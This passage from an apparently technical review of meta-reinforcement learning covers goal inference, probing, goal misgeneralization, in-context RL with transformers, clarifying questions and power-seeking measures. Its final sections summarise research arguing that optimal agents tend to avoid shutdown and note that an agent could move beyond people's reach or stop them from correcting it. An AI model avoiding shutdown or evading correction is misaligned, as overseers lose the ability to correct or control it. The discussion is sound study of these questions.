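Forty training goals were enough when the goal had one coordinate, a small number compared with the worst-case bounds. Imaginary goals made by averaging the codes of existing tasks worked less well. Rimon and colleagues suggest that the shape of the task may be the reason, since the real goals all lie on the arc and none lie inside it. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) instead fills the gaps by approximating how rewards and dynamics change close to a training task and generating data for nearby tasks.

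### Between the training goals and beyond them

Adding training goals from the same range covers that range more densely, but it may not help an agent whose new goal lies outside it. In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents controlling simulated bodies did almost as well on new tasks that fell between the training tasks as on familiar ones. The drop in performance was larger when the new tasks lay beyond the training range.

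*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) separates the effect of the number of training tasks from the effect of their spread. The researchers trained 480 transformers, each on 4 to 2,048 prediction tasks drawn from a narrow or a wide range. With too few tasks, the networks failed even on new tasks from the training range. With many tasks from a narrow range, they did well inside that range and poorly outside it. They did well in both places only when trained on many tasks from a wide range. The networks only made predictions and took no actions, so the experiment is evidence about inference but not about probing.

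*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test with hidden goals. The agent has to find a goal on a plane while an unknown wind pushes it off course. Training included every wind direction but no goal in the upper-left quarter of the plane. An agent that is Bayes-optimal for this training has no reason to search that quarter, and an ordinary meta-RL agent did badly when the goal was there.

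The researchers' own method, MetaBFM, trains one network to act in two ways. In one mode it behaves like an ordinary meta-RL agent. In the other, it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of learned features, as GLiBRL does, and fits the weights $z$ to the rewards observed so far:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \big(r_i - \phi(s_i)^{\top} z\big)^2.$$

The network has learned to act well for many values of $z$ without using any task's rewards, so the fitted weights can represent a goal that no training task had. On goals in the missing quarter, this mode clearly outperformed ordinary meta-RL. It kept improving for more than 20 episodes, although the network had trained on runs of only three episodes.

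The result was similar for a simulated walker that trained in 10,000 randomly varied bodies and worlds, always with the same reward for walking forward. When the reward changed to walking backward or crouching, the fitted mode adapted but ordinary meta-RL did not. However, the fitted mode was noticeably weaker on the familiar walking task. A narrow prior helps when it is right, because the agent needs less evidence to settle on a goal.

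Language agents also do worse on new kinds of task. Jiang and colleagues trained their model on four types of household chore in the text game ALFWorld and tested it on two others. Its success rate was at least 90% on the familiar types, but 81% and 50% on the new ones. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning reached only 58% and 36% on the new types. The game states the goal of each chore in words, so the model only has to discover where things are and which actions work.

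Varied training can also hinder an agent that keeps learning after its goals change. Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a series of task distributions. More varied training led to a smaller drop in success at each change, but with too much variety the agents stopped improving on the new tasks. The agents saw a description of the object they had to make, so they had to learn how to reach the goal but didn't have to work out which goal applied.

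### A failure that more training tasks did not cure

Poor performance on a new task can have causes other than unfamiliarity. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) introduces a game in which an agent dips stones into potions to raise the stones' value. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does and what each kind of stone is worth. It stays the same for ten rounds, each with three new stones and twelve potions, and then changes. All 167,424 chemistries follow the same general rules. For example, potions come in fixed pairs with opposite effects.

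The researchers could calculate the exact belief over chemistries, so they built an ideal observer that updates this belief and searches for the best actions within the current round. They compared it with an agent that is told the chemistry, a simple rule that uses potions at random until a stone reaches its top value, and two trained agents with memory. One of these used a transformer, and they trained it both on the full 3D game and on a symbolic version without images or movement:

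| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Told the chemistry | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Transformer, 3D game | 156.2 |
| Transformer, symbolic game | 155.4 |
| Random rule | 145.7 |
| Recurrent network, 3D game | 140.2 |

Even in the symbolic game, the transformer closed only 7% of the gap between the random rule and the ideal observer. A shortage of training tasks can't explain this, because the transformer had trained on a billion symbolic episodes, enough to cover each chemistry thousands of times, and the test chemistries came from the same distribution.

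The agent did gather useful evidence. The researchers calculated that an ideal observer, given the agent's actions and their results, would have had little uncertainty left about the chemistry. But the agent used as many potions in the last round as in the first, whereas the ideal observer used fewer. A model that ignores how potions are paired also fitted the agent's choices better than one that uses the pairing.

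To locate the fault, the researchers trained further agents with extra help. In the symbolic game, an agent given the exact belief as an input scored far higher, used fewer potions as the rounds went by and took advantage of the pairs. An agent given the true chemistry came close to the ideal observer. The network could therefore learn to act on a belief but had not learned to form one.

In the 3D game, the same inputs helped less until the agent also received a symbolic description of the objects in front of it. This suggests the agent had trouble connecting the belief with the images. Training it to predict how many stones and potions of each kind were visible also helped greatly. In the symbolic game, training on such predictions brought the score close to the ideal observer's without any privileged information at test time.

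Alchemy is a harder test of inference than of probing. An ideal player gains only about 4 points from being told the chemistry, because experimenting with a potion often improves the stone as well.

### A partner that had always been right

Agents can also learn to find the hidden goal by a shortcut that stops working after training. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, trained an agent to visit colored spheres in a hidden order. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the right sphere and −1 for entering a wrong one. An order and its reverse both count as correct, so a random guess at the order is right one time in three with four spheres and one time in twelve with five. The agent can experiment, or it can follow a partner that knows the order. The partner sometimes disappears, so the agent also has to remember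 the route.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues paired this agent with a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent kept following the partner and losing reward, although its inputs included the reward. It scored far worse than random actions would have. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent repeated a wrong route even after the partner had left.

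Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, which means that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They contrast it with a simple breakdown, which they produced by turning the agent's view upside down. The agent then got stuck and did nothing coherent, which would usually score about 0 or 1. Following the bad partner was worse because the agent still navigated well.

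#### Was the agent's inference wrong?

The partner plays the same role as the sign at the locking doors. If every sign in training was right, the best policy is to obey the sign without checking it. In training, Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent had only nearly perfect partners, so following them was an excellent strategy.

An agent with even slight doubts about its partner should still have changed course. Suppose one training partner in a thousand had been misleading, and that an agent enters a wrong sphere by accident on 5% of visits when following a good partner, but on every visit when following a misleading one. Each penalty then makes the odds that the partner is misleading 20 times higher. Those odds start at 1 to 999, so after three penalties the probability is 89%.

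The agent's persistence in following a misleading partner is consistent with its training, because if such partners had a probability of exactly zero, no number of penalties could raise it. But it isn't correct inference, because a long run of penalties while following a reliable partner is also almost impossible under the training distribution. Training therefore didn't determine how the agent would respond to such a run, and the network happened to generalize by continuing to follow.

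The training also removed a reason to learn to work without a partner. In a small, flat world with four spheres, Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent first learned to follow its partner, then to remember what the partner had shown it, and finally to work out the correct order of the spheres by experimenting alone. Their main agent trained on a curriculum that made the worlds harder whenever the agent was benefiting enough from its partner, and this agent never began experimenting alone.

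Both groups recommend training with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones. Shah and colleagues show that a little variety can be enough in a simpler case, the video game CoinRun, where the coin normally lies at the far right of every level. Agents trained on such levels run to the end and usually ignore a coin placed elsewhere. When the coin's position varied within the last 20% of the level during training, agents learned to find it anywhere. The designer must still guess which fixed feature of training will later change.

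A habit of probing can misgeneralize too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 2021 language model, ten examples of asking the user for two unknown values and then evaluating an expression. The model also handled expressions with one or three unknowns. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it often asked a redundant question such as "What's 6?", although its instructions were to answer once all the values were known.

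### Wrong prior, wrong update or untrained policy

An agent that fails on an unfamiliar goal may have started from the wrong probabilities, misread the evidence, or reached the right belief without having learned how to act on it. The return is low in all three cases, but the remedies differ. The first problem calls for more varied training goals, the second for better training in inference, and the third for more practice at acting on the beliefs that the new goals produce.

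| Explanation | Observation that supports it |
|---|---|
| Wrong prior | An exact Bayesian agent that uses the training distribution as its prior fails in the same way |
| Wrong update | The exact agent succeeds, but the trained agent's belief differs from the exact one after the same evidence |
| Policy untrained on the belief | The trained agent's belief is correct and affects its actions, but the actions are poor |

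The robot with three training goals fits the first row, since an exact Bayesian agent with the same list of goals would take the same route. If the prior is wrong but gives the true goal some probability, the agent should recover as evidence accumulates, at the rate Bayes' rule predicts. Until then, it has no separate reason to be careful, because a Bayes-optimal agent is neutral to ambiguity.

Alchemy fits the second row. The training distribution was right, and agents that received the exact belief did much better. However, these agents had the belief as an input from the start of training. Giving the exact belief to an already trained agent would be a different experiment, because its policy was trained only on the beliefs its own memory produced.

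To diagnose why an agent fails on an unfamiliar goal, researchers first have to test it on familiar ones, because it may not have mastered those either, as with Kuo and colleagues' RL² agents on the moving Tiger task. Researchers can read a belief even from an untrained network's memory, so changing the belief and checking whether the agent's actions change too is more informative than only reading it.

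Grigsby and colleagues' results show how to separate a third explanation, missing skills, from the other two. MetaBFM failed on five robot-arm tasks of kinds absent from training, both in its ordinary mode and in the mode that explicitly fits the reward. The researchers then gave it a new reward for reaching hidden targets, chosen from places it had already visited while exploring. It improved steadily in the fitted mode but stayed near chance in the ordinary mode. The method could therefore infer an unfamiliar goal when the necessary movements were familiar, which suggests that it failed the five tasks because it lacked the skills to act on what it inferred.

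The agent with the misleading partner probably failed for more than one reason. Its training gave bad partners almost no probability, so its prior was wrong. But it also failed to find the order when it had no partner to mislead it. Even if it had correctly believed that its partner was unreliable, it would not have had a trained way to search alone. Training with occasional bad partners would correct the prior, but the agent would also need enough practice without a good partner to learn what to do instead.

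## Transformers and language models that infer the goal in context

An agent that always has a knowledgeable partner to follow may never learn to search alone. The same can happen to a network trained to imitate recorded actions, as many transformer agents are. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, keeps its recent inputs in a *context window* and can use any part of them to produce each output. Researchers call it *in-context learning* when a network gets better at a task because of what its window contains, while its weights stay fixed. They call it in-context reinforcement learning if the window holds states, actions and rewards.

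RL² also adapts with fixed weights, but its recurrent network has to compress the history into a hidden state of fixed size. A transformer keeps the history itself and loses only what no longer fits in its context window. The training target often differs too, since RL² trains for reward while many in-context agents train to predict recorded actions.

The choice of network is separate from the choice of training target, and the target matters more for probing. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found that, on a bandit task, RL² generally did no better with a transformer than with its original recurrent network.

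### Imitating an agent that is still learning

Algorithm Distillation, the method that Laskin and colleagues introduced, trains a transformer to imitate the whole course of another agent's learning:

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate agent on each of many tasks. Each agent has one fixed goal, and the program saves everything it does, from its first clumsy episode to its last good one.
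2. The program cuts these recordings into stretches that span several episodes.
3. The transformer learns to predict each action from the history before it, by minimizing

$$-\sum_{n}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $n$ numbers the recordings.

The recorded agent keeps improving, so to predict the agent's next actions well, the transformer must output actions slightly better than those in its context window. On a new task, the window fills with the transformer's own attempts, and predicting in the same way makes each attempt a little better than the last.

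One test was the Dark Room, a 9×9 grid where the agent observes its own position but not the goal's. Each episode starts in the center and lasts 20 steps, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step at the goal. After training on 2,000 recordings, the transformer learned to find new goals and matched the final performance of RL². It did the same on two harder versions, and came within 13% of RL² in a 3D maze where its only input was images. A transformer trained only on recordings of experts mostly failed to explore, because the experts already had the goal's location and their recordings contained no searching to imitate.

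The window also had to be long enough to show improvement. In-context learning began to appear when the window covered about one episode, and it became nearly optimal at two to four episodes.

Imitating a learner can even be an advantage when the goals change. In Laskin and colleagues' bandit, the better arms had odd numbers 95% of the time in training and even numbers 95% of the time in the test. Algorithm Distillation and RL² both did well under the training odds, but only Algorithm Distillation coped with the reversal. RL² trains for reward, so it should learn to favor odd arms. Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer to imitate recordings of another algorithm, which judges each arm by the highest payoff the evidence plausibly allows and has no preference for odd numbers. The transformer therefore didn't pick up the odd-number pattern, which was useful in training but misleading in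 the test.

The transformer can learn faster than the agent it imitates, for example when the researchers keep only every tenth episode of a recording. But it still learns its ways of getting information from that agent. At the locking doors, each recorded agent would train with the reward behind one fixed door. It would gradually learn which door, and it would learn not to read the sign, since reading would only reduce its reward. A transformer trained on these recordings would try the doors over several episodes and settle on the right one, but it would have no example of an agent reading the sign to find out which door has the reward.

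The Dark Room results don't show efficient search either. An agent has 80 cells to check besides its starting cell and can visit at most 20 per episode, so a well-planned search needs at least four episodes to check them all, and probably a few more. Laskin and colleagues followed their agents for 1,000 episodes and compared them with RL² and the recorded algorithm, not with the best possible search.

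### Imitating an agent that knows the goal

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) has a different target. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, give the network a record $D$ of past interactions with a task and a state $s$, and train it to predict the action that the informed policy would take there. With enough data, the best prediction is

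$$\pi(a \mid s, D) = \sum_g b_D(g)\, \pi_g(a \mid s),$$

where $b_D$ is the belief that the record supports and $\pi_g$ is the informed policy for goal $g$.

DPT is trained on the same target that Ortega and colleagues used with expert answers. The result is again posterior sampling, and an agent that follows this strategy never reads the sign at the locking doors. DPT can still learn to use evidence that it would never gather itself. If a record happens to include a reading of the sign, the correct answer agrees with that reading, so the network learns to go through the door it indicates.

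Lee and colleagues prove the equivalence with posterior sampling under certain conditions. The network must fit its training data exactly, and whoever collected the records must not have used hidden knowledge of the goal. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the method in the same way. (Real networks only approximate this, as Chen and colleagues found when they altered records in ways that should not have mattered.)

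For problems longer than one step, the proof also requires a change to the training. Suppose, for example, that two equally likely goals lie three steps to the left and three steps to the right. Posterior sampling picks one and walks there in three steps. The original DPT adds to its record only after the episode ends, so at every position it chooses left or right with equal probability, and it takes nine steps on average to reach one of the goals.

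In the modified version, the network also receives the actions already taken in the episode, and it trains on examples where an agent that knew the goal chose those actions. After stepping left once, the network therefore acts as if an agent that knew the goal had chosen that step, and it keeps going left. Treating one's own guesses as evidence is normally a mistake, but here it makes the agent stick to one guess until the episode ends.

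#### What the experiments test

On bandits with five arms, DPT explored as well as Thompson sampling and another standard algorithm, although its training never explicitly rewarded exploration. In a 10×10 Dark Room with 100 steps per episode, Lee and colleagues trained it on 80 goals and tested it on the other 20. Given records of random movement that earned an average total reward of 1.1, it earned 61.5. When it collected its own record, it found the goals faster than Algorithm Distillation and ended with a higher return than RL². The comparison with RL² is slightly uneven, because DPT had up to 40 episodes and RL² had the four it was trained for.

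Neither task could reveal the method's limitation. Any arm might be the best one and any cell might hold the goal, so every useful test is also an action an informed agent might take.

Lee and colleagues also prove that the total reward DPT loses over $K$ episodes grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. DPT can meet this guarantee without ever reading a sign. If the reward stays behind the same locking door for many episodes, DPT loses 0.5 on average in the first episode and nothing afterward. Reading the sign first would lose only the penalty $c$, but this difference occurs once, so it hardly affects a long-run total and matters far more when there is only one attempt.

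Who collected the training data also matters. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats DPT as one of several kinds of training that differ in whose actions the transformer imitates, and finds that DPT's target does not depend on the algorithm that gathered the data. This no longer holds if the data come from someone who knows the right action. When Lee and colleagues mixed expert choices into the training records of some bandits, the network became more conservative, behaving like an algorithm that prefers arms whose payoff is high even on a pessimistic estimate. This makes sense because an expert pulls the best arm often, so the number of pulls becomes evidence about which arm is best.

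### How the training target changes the policy

The doors make the differences easy to compare. Suppose the sign is perfect and reading it subtracts 0.1:

| What the network trains to do | What it should learn at the locking doors |
|---|---|
| Imitate agents that are each learning one fixed task | Try doors, and settle on the right one over repeated attempts |
| Imitate an agent that knows the goal | Choose each door with the probability that it is right |
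| Imitate a Bayes-optimal agent that does not know the goal | Read the sign, then choose |
| Maximize return while the goal is hidden | Read the sign, then choose, if training finds this policy |

A network can therefore learn to probe by imitating a demonstrator that probes. Duan and colleagues' network matched the Gittins agent on new bandits after imitating it. However, somebody first has to produce such a demonstrator. Training for return does not require one, but the agent can stop reading signs before it has learned to use them.

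### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the Adaptive Agent (AdA), a transformer trained to maximize return on a pool of 25 billion tasks in simulated 3D worlds. During training, AdA gets between one and six attempts at each task and keeps its memory between attempts.

AdA is told its goal, such as holding a black cube, but the rules by which objects turn into other objects may be hidden. One test task starts without a black cube. Bringing the right pair of objects together creates one, but bringing the wrong pair together destroys objects that the agent needs. AdA tried different combinations, found the one that worked, and carried it out more efficiently in later attempts. The same mathematics applies as when the goal is hidden, except that the agent's belief is about rules instead of goals.

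Given more attempts, AdA scored higher on its last attempt in over 80% of new tasks. On 30 tasks designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players. The researchers call its exploration "hypothesis-driven", which fairly describes how it tried combinations but does not establish that AdA would give up reward for information. AdA earns nothing until the black cube exists, so it loses no reward by experimenting, and any experiment might produce the cube.

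#### Did it explore more when it had longer to benefit?

AdA receives the number of remaining attempts as an input, so the researchers could check whether it used the first attempt differently when more would follow. Its first-attempt scores were almost identical whether it had one attempt or eight, so they show no sign that it did.

Norman and Clune take this to mean that AdA always maximized the return of the current episode. The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that AdA did not give up a measurable amount of reward in the first attempt. The paper also found that AdA's score with a single attempt matched that of an agent trained only on single attempts, so training for later attempts had not lowered its reward in the first.

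This could still be the best policy if exploring never required giving up reward on the first attempt. Testing that would require tasks with a safe alternative. Suppose an agent can reach only one of three objects in each attempt. The first always gives a reward of 0.6. One of the other two gives 1 and the other gives 0, with even odds as to which, and their rewards stay the same in every attempt. With a single attempt, the agent should choose the first object. With eight, it should try one of the uncertain objects first, because that yields 7.5 in total on average, compared with 4.8 for always choosing the first object. Its average first-attempt score should therefore fall from 0.6 to 0.5. If many of AdA's test tasks had been like this, equal first-attempt scores would have shown that it failed to adjust to the number of attempts.

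The DeepMind researchers leave both explanations open and suggest how training might have discouraged sacrifice. AdA learned from the rewards of every attempt but discounted later rewards. Discounting can have a large effect because an attempt lasts 75 to 300 steps. Even a discount factor of 0.99 per step would reduce a reward 300 steps away to 5% of its value.

The number of attempts allowed in training also affected how long agents kept improving. An agent trained on up to six attempts stopped improving after about 13 attempts. When the researchers raised the training maximum to 24 and lengthened the agent's memory to match, agents kept adapting over runs of more than half an hour.

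AdA also departs from the simple theory in how it selects training tasks. An automatic curriculum favors tasks on which the agent still has the most to learn, so the training distribution differs from that of the original pool. In theory, this distorts the agent's prior. Yet agents trained with a curriculum did much better on tasks from the original distribution than an agent trained on tasks sampled uniformly from the pool. For an agent this far from optimal, learning the skills at all was evidently more important than learning exactly how likely each task was.

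### From poor exploration to training across attempts

Hoppmann and Scholz observe that large pretrained models increasingly show abilities that once required specially designed training, and that it is hard to tell without precise measures whether this is genuine meta-learning. Pretraining is also a form of imitation, because a language model learns to predict text by many writers, some of whom knew what they were looking for and some of whom did not. The training target alone therefore does not determine whether the model will probe.

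In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that language models of the time did not explore reliably on simple bandits without substantial help. Only GPT-4 explored well, and only when it reasoned step by step and was given a computed summary of its past results rather than the raw history. The models tested are now several generations old.

Jiang and colleagues then trained for exploration directly, using a small open model, Qwen3-4B. Their method of training over three successive attempts, called LaMer, starts each attempt from the same position and stops as soon as one succeeds. The comparison models received ordinary reinforcement learning on independent attempts, with the same number of attempts per weight update. The best of the four ordinary algorithms, GiGPO, compares with LaMer as follows:

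| Task | Training | Solved on first attempt | Within two | Within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Ordinary | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | Ordinary | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| Minesweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Simulated shop | Ordinary | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Simulated shop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

Without any training, the same model solved at most 13% of the tasks in three attempts, even when prompted to reason or to reflect on its mistakes. LaMer's advantage over ordinary training after three attempts was about 19 percentage points on Minesweeper and 14 in the shop. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.)

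Part of this advantage comes from remembering earlier attempts, which the ordinary models in the table could not access. When Jiang and colleagues gave these models that access, their success rates within three attempts changed to 47.9%, 60.4% and 74.0%, which leaves LaMer ahead by 8, 14 and 15 points.

#### Does the model sacrifice its first attempt?

On Minesweeper and the shopping task, LaMer did worse than ordinary training on the first attempt and much better afterward. Of the Minesweeper boards it failed at first, it solved 40% on the second attempt, compared with 6% for the ordinary model without memory. If success on each further attempt counts for a fixed fraction of success on the one before, LaMer comes out ahead on both tasks once that fraction exceeds about 0.36. LaMer was trained with a fraction of 0.6. The ordinary model is better on these tasks for a user who needs the right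 answer the first time.

This pattern fits an agent that gives up early reward for information, but it has another possible explanation. A failed attempt at Minesweeper reveals where a mine is, and the mines stay in place for the next attempt, so an agent can learn a lot from failing without trying to gather information. The lower first-attempt score also did not recur when Jiang and colleagues trained another model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Minesweeper. There, LaMer was ahead from the first attempt, at 47.7% against 39.1%.

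The test that DeepMind's researchers ran on AdA would directly check whether the model sacrifices its first attempt on purpose. If it does, it should do better on that attempt when told it will get no others.

Other experiments help explain the gains. LaMer produced more varied attempts than ordinary training did, but less varied ones than the untrained model. Variety alone is not enough, since the untrained model rarely succeeded. The best weight for later attempts was 0.6 for Sokoban and the shop but 0.9 for Minesweeper, where what the agent uncovers on one attempt is most useful on the next.

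Keeping only the model's written reflections on earlier attempts in memory worked better on all three tasks than keeping the full record of moves or keeping both. On Sokoban, success within three attempts was 56.4% with reflections alone and 34.8% with the record alone. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 explored well only when it had a summary. But the reflections are not always sound. In one published example, the model recommends a Minesweeper cell because it is not next to any revealed cell, then mentions the revealed "2" beside it.

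LaMer also kept its lead on harder versions of the games, by 10 points on the hardest Sokoban boards and 5 on the hardest Minesweeper boards. Training took about twice as long because the attempts have to run one after another.

All of these tasks give the model its goal. The shopping task, for instance, specifies the shoes, their size and color, and the maximum price. But like AdA, the model has to learn about its surroundings. A hidden goal arises more naturally when a person asks for something without saying exactly what they want.

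### Clarifying questions as probes

An assistant that receives an ambiguous request can act on its best guess or ask what the person means. The question is a probe, and its price is the person's time and patience. If the likeliest interpretation has probability $p$, acting on a wrong one loses $L$, and asking subtracts $c$, then an assistant that expects a clear answer should ask when

$$c < (1 - p)\,L.$$

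The loss $L$ includes the work of correcting the mistake, so the same doubt can justify a question in one case and not in another. Suppose an assistant is 90% sure what the user wants. If it is drafting an email that the user can easily correct, $L$ might be 0.2, and a question is worth asking only if the penalty for asking is below 0.02. If it is about to delete unrecoverable files, $L$ might be 5, and the threshold rises to 0.5. When the penalty lies between these thresholds, a model that asks whenever its confidence is below some fixed level will get one of the two cases wrong.

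The training target has the same influence here as in the doors example. If a model learns from answers by people who knew what the user wanted, its examples contain no questions, and it should learn to guess each goal with the probability it assigns to that goal, as DPT does. If training scores only the next reply, asking a question can only lower the score, because the better answer comes a turn later. Scoring the whole conversation removes that problem, but heavily discounting later rewards can bring it back. Suppose each turn of delay multiplied the reward by 0.6, the factor that Jiang and colleagues apply between attempts. Asking a question with no other penalty and getting a perfect answer would then be worth 0.6, so the model should prefer to act at once on a guess that is 70% likely to be right.

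Training can just as easily produce the opposite error. If a simulated user answers every question and the model isn't penalized for asking, $c$ is zero, and the best policy is to ask whenever any doubt could affect the result. A model trained this way would ask real users too many questions, even though it had learned its objective perfectly.

Both errors have appeared in experiments. Sin and colleagues' untrained models committed too early, and Gopher asked redundant questions. As with the sign, varying the penalty for asking would help to show whether a model weighs that penalty or only follows a habit. A model that has learned the value of questions should stop asking when the request already contains the answer, or when a mistake would be easier to fix than the question would be to answer.

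## Whether goal uncertainty makes trained agents keep their options open

An assistant that asks what its user wants is probing. If it expects the user to say more soon, it can also hedge by delaying actions it can't undo. Researchers have worked out which positions keep many goals within reach and when waiting in one is best, but few experiments record where trained agents wait.

### POWER: average success across goals

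Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, score a state by how well an agent could do from there if it knew its goal, averaged over a distribution of goals. They call this score POWER:

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \sum_g p(g)\,\big[V_g^*(s) - R_g(s)\big].$$

Here $V_g^*(s)$ is the informed policy's expected return from $s$ when the goal is $g$. The formula subtracts the current state's reward because the agent can no longer affect it. The fraction in front keeps the score finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

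Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay in a state for good or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

The formula picks the best policy for each goal separately, then averages the values. Apart from the rescaling, POWER is therefore the value of a position to an agent that learns its goal as soon as it arrives. An agent should wait at the doors with an announcement after two steps but not at the silent doors. POWER is the same for both pairs because it does not depend on whether any evidence is coming.

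Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, add the delay. In their model, a person states the goal at step $t$, and the agent learns nothing about it before then. A policy's expected return, rescaled by $1-\gamma$, is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^i \bar{R}(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\, \mathrm{POWER}(s_t)\right].$$

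The first part is the average reward the agent collects up to the announcement, and the second is the POWER of the state it is in then. A taxi driver without a passenger faces this trade-off when choosing where to wait for a range of likely customers. If the announcement never comes, only the average reward counts.

The announcement may also come at an unpredictable time. If it has the same chance $p$ of coming at every step, whether the agent should keep waiting doesn't depend on how long it has already waited. At the locking doors, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, waiting for the announcement earns $1 - 0.1/p$ on average. If $p$ is above 0.2, the agent should wait until the announcement comes, however long that takes.

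A position with high POWER need not be midway between the goals. For example, an agent on the line might have equally likely goals at −4 and +4, earn 1 for every step it spends at the right one, and have a discount factor of 0.9. The midpoint then has a POWER of 0.73, but −3 has 0.77, because discounting again favors being close to one goal.

### Empowerment: influence without goals

Empowerment is a related measure that uses no goals or rewards. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later observations, which is the most information, in bits, that its actions could carry about those observations. It measures the influence an agent could have, whether or not the agent uses that influence. In a deterministic world where the agent observes its state, empowerment over $n$ steps is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent could be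 in after $n$ steps.

Suppose the line ends at the two goals. An agent in the middle can reach five positions in two steps, so its empowerment is about 2.3 bits. An agent at −3 can reach four, so its empowerment is 2 bits. Empowerment therefore ranks the middle above −3, the opposite of POWER's ranking, because it counts every reachable position equally, while POWER depends on how quickly the agent can reach the two positions that might be the goal.

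Empowerment and POWER can also disagree about intermediate choices. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent passes through one of two intermediate states to one of two final states. In one layout the first choice fixes the second, and in the other the agent can choose freely both times. The usual form of empowerment is the same for both layouts, because the agent can reach two states at each stage. POWER is generally higher with two free choices, because the agent can collect the best reward at both stages.

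*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures empowerment over the agent's whole path instead of its endpoint. This distinguishes the two layouts, giving 1 bit for the one with two possible paths and 2 bits for the one with four.

### The argument from goal uncertainty to hedging

The case for expecting trained agents to keep their options open has four premises:

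1. The agent is uncertain about its goal when it acts.
2. It will learn more in time to use the information.
3. Committing to the wrong goal is costly to undo.
4. Training has found the best policy, or something close to it.

If all four hold and waiting isn't too costly, the agent should hedge. Each premise can fail.

#### The agent may know its goal

An agent that knows its goal gains nothing by waiting, and even an uncertain agent should stop hedging once the evidence is strong enough. With the locking doors and an announcement after two steps, waiting earns 0.8, while going through the likelier door earns an average reward equal to the probability that it is the right one. The agent should therefore stop waiting once it is more than 80% sure which door is right.

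An agent can have reasons to keep its options open even when it is certain of its goal. Turner and colleagues consider every way of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. In environments with certain symmetries, an action that leads to more options is optimal in at least as many of these versions as one that leads to fewer. In each version, the agent knows exactly what it is rewarded for. Most of these agents avoid shutdown if they maximize average reward over unlimited time, because shutdown is a single end state and some other reachable state usually has a higher reward.

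An agent that keeps its options open for a known goal can still choose differently from one that hedges. In another of their examples, one turning leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, from which the agent can reach three end states. The other leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, from which it can reach only two of those three. The first turning is a detour unless the third end state is the best, so an agent that knows its goal takes it only a third of the time. An agent that will learn its goal just after the turning should always take the first one, provided it is patient enough that the delay doesn't matter.

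Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, apply the known-goal argument to training. They assume that an agent learns one of the many goals consistent with its training rewards, and they prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that the proof roughly assumes the agent is equally likely to learn each of those goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that a tendency to avoid shutdown does not by itself imply a tendency to disempower people.

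However strong or weak these arguments are, they mean that agents may keep their options open for a reason other than goal uncertainty. An observer who sees an agent avoid an irreversible step therefore can't conclude that the agent is uncertain about its goal.

#### The evidence may come too late

The best place to wait for evidence depends on when it will arrive. Qi, Dhillon and Vladimirsky (2021), in *Optimality and robustness in path-planning under initial uncertainty*, consider a Mars rover that has several possible targets and will learn the right one at time $T$. To minimize total travel time, the rover should head for the point with the shortest expected journey to the target, among those it can reach by $T$.

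In their example, with four targets on a square of side 1, the rover's best starting direction depends strongly on whether $T$ is 0.08 or 0.4. When $T$ is above about 0.45, the rover has time to reach the best waiting point on the whole map, so a longer delay doesn't change where it should wait.

*Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026) examines a choice between two rewards, one of uncertain value, when the agent receives noisy observations over time. Delay is often optimal if the rewards are hard to tell apart at first and waiting for more observations has little downside.

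In the 2022 model from Turner and colleagues, the agent is told the intended goal whatever it does. In practice, an agent could move too far away for people to correct it, or stop them from trying. A position with high POWER could then make the agent less likely to ever learn the intended goal.

#### The wrong step may be easy to undo

Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' POWER can differ by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. A patient agent that can move freely therefore has little reason to care exactly where it waits, unless a deadline means it can't make up lost steps.

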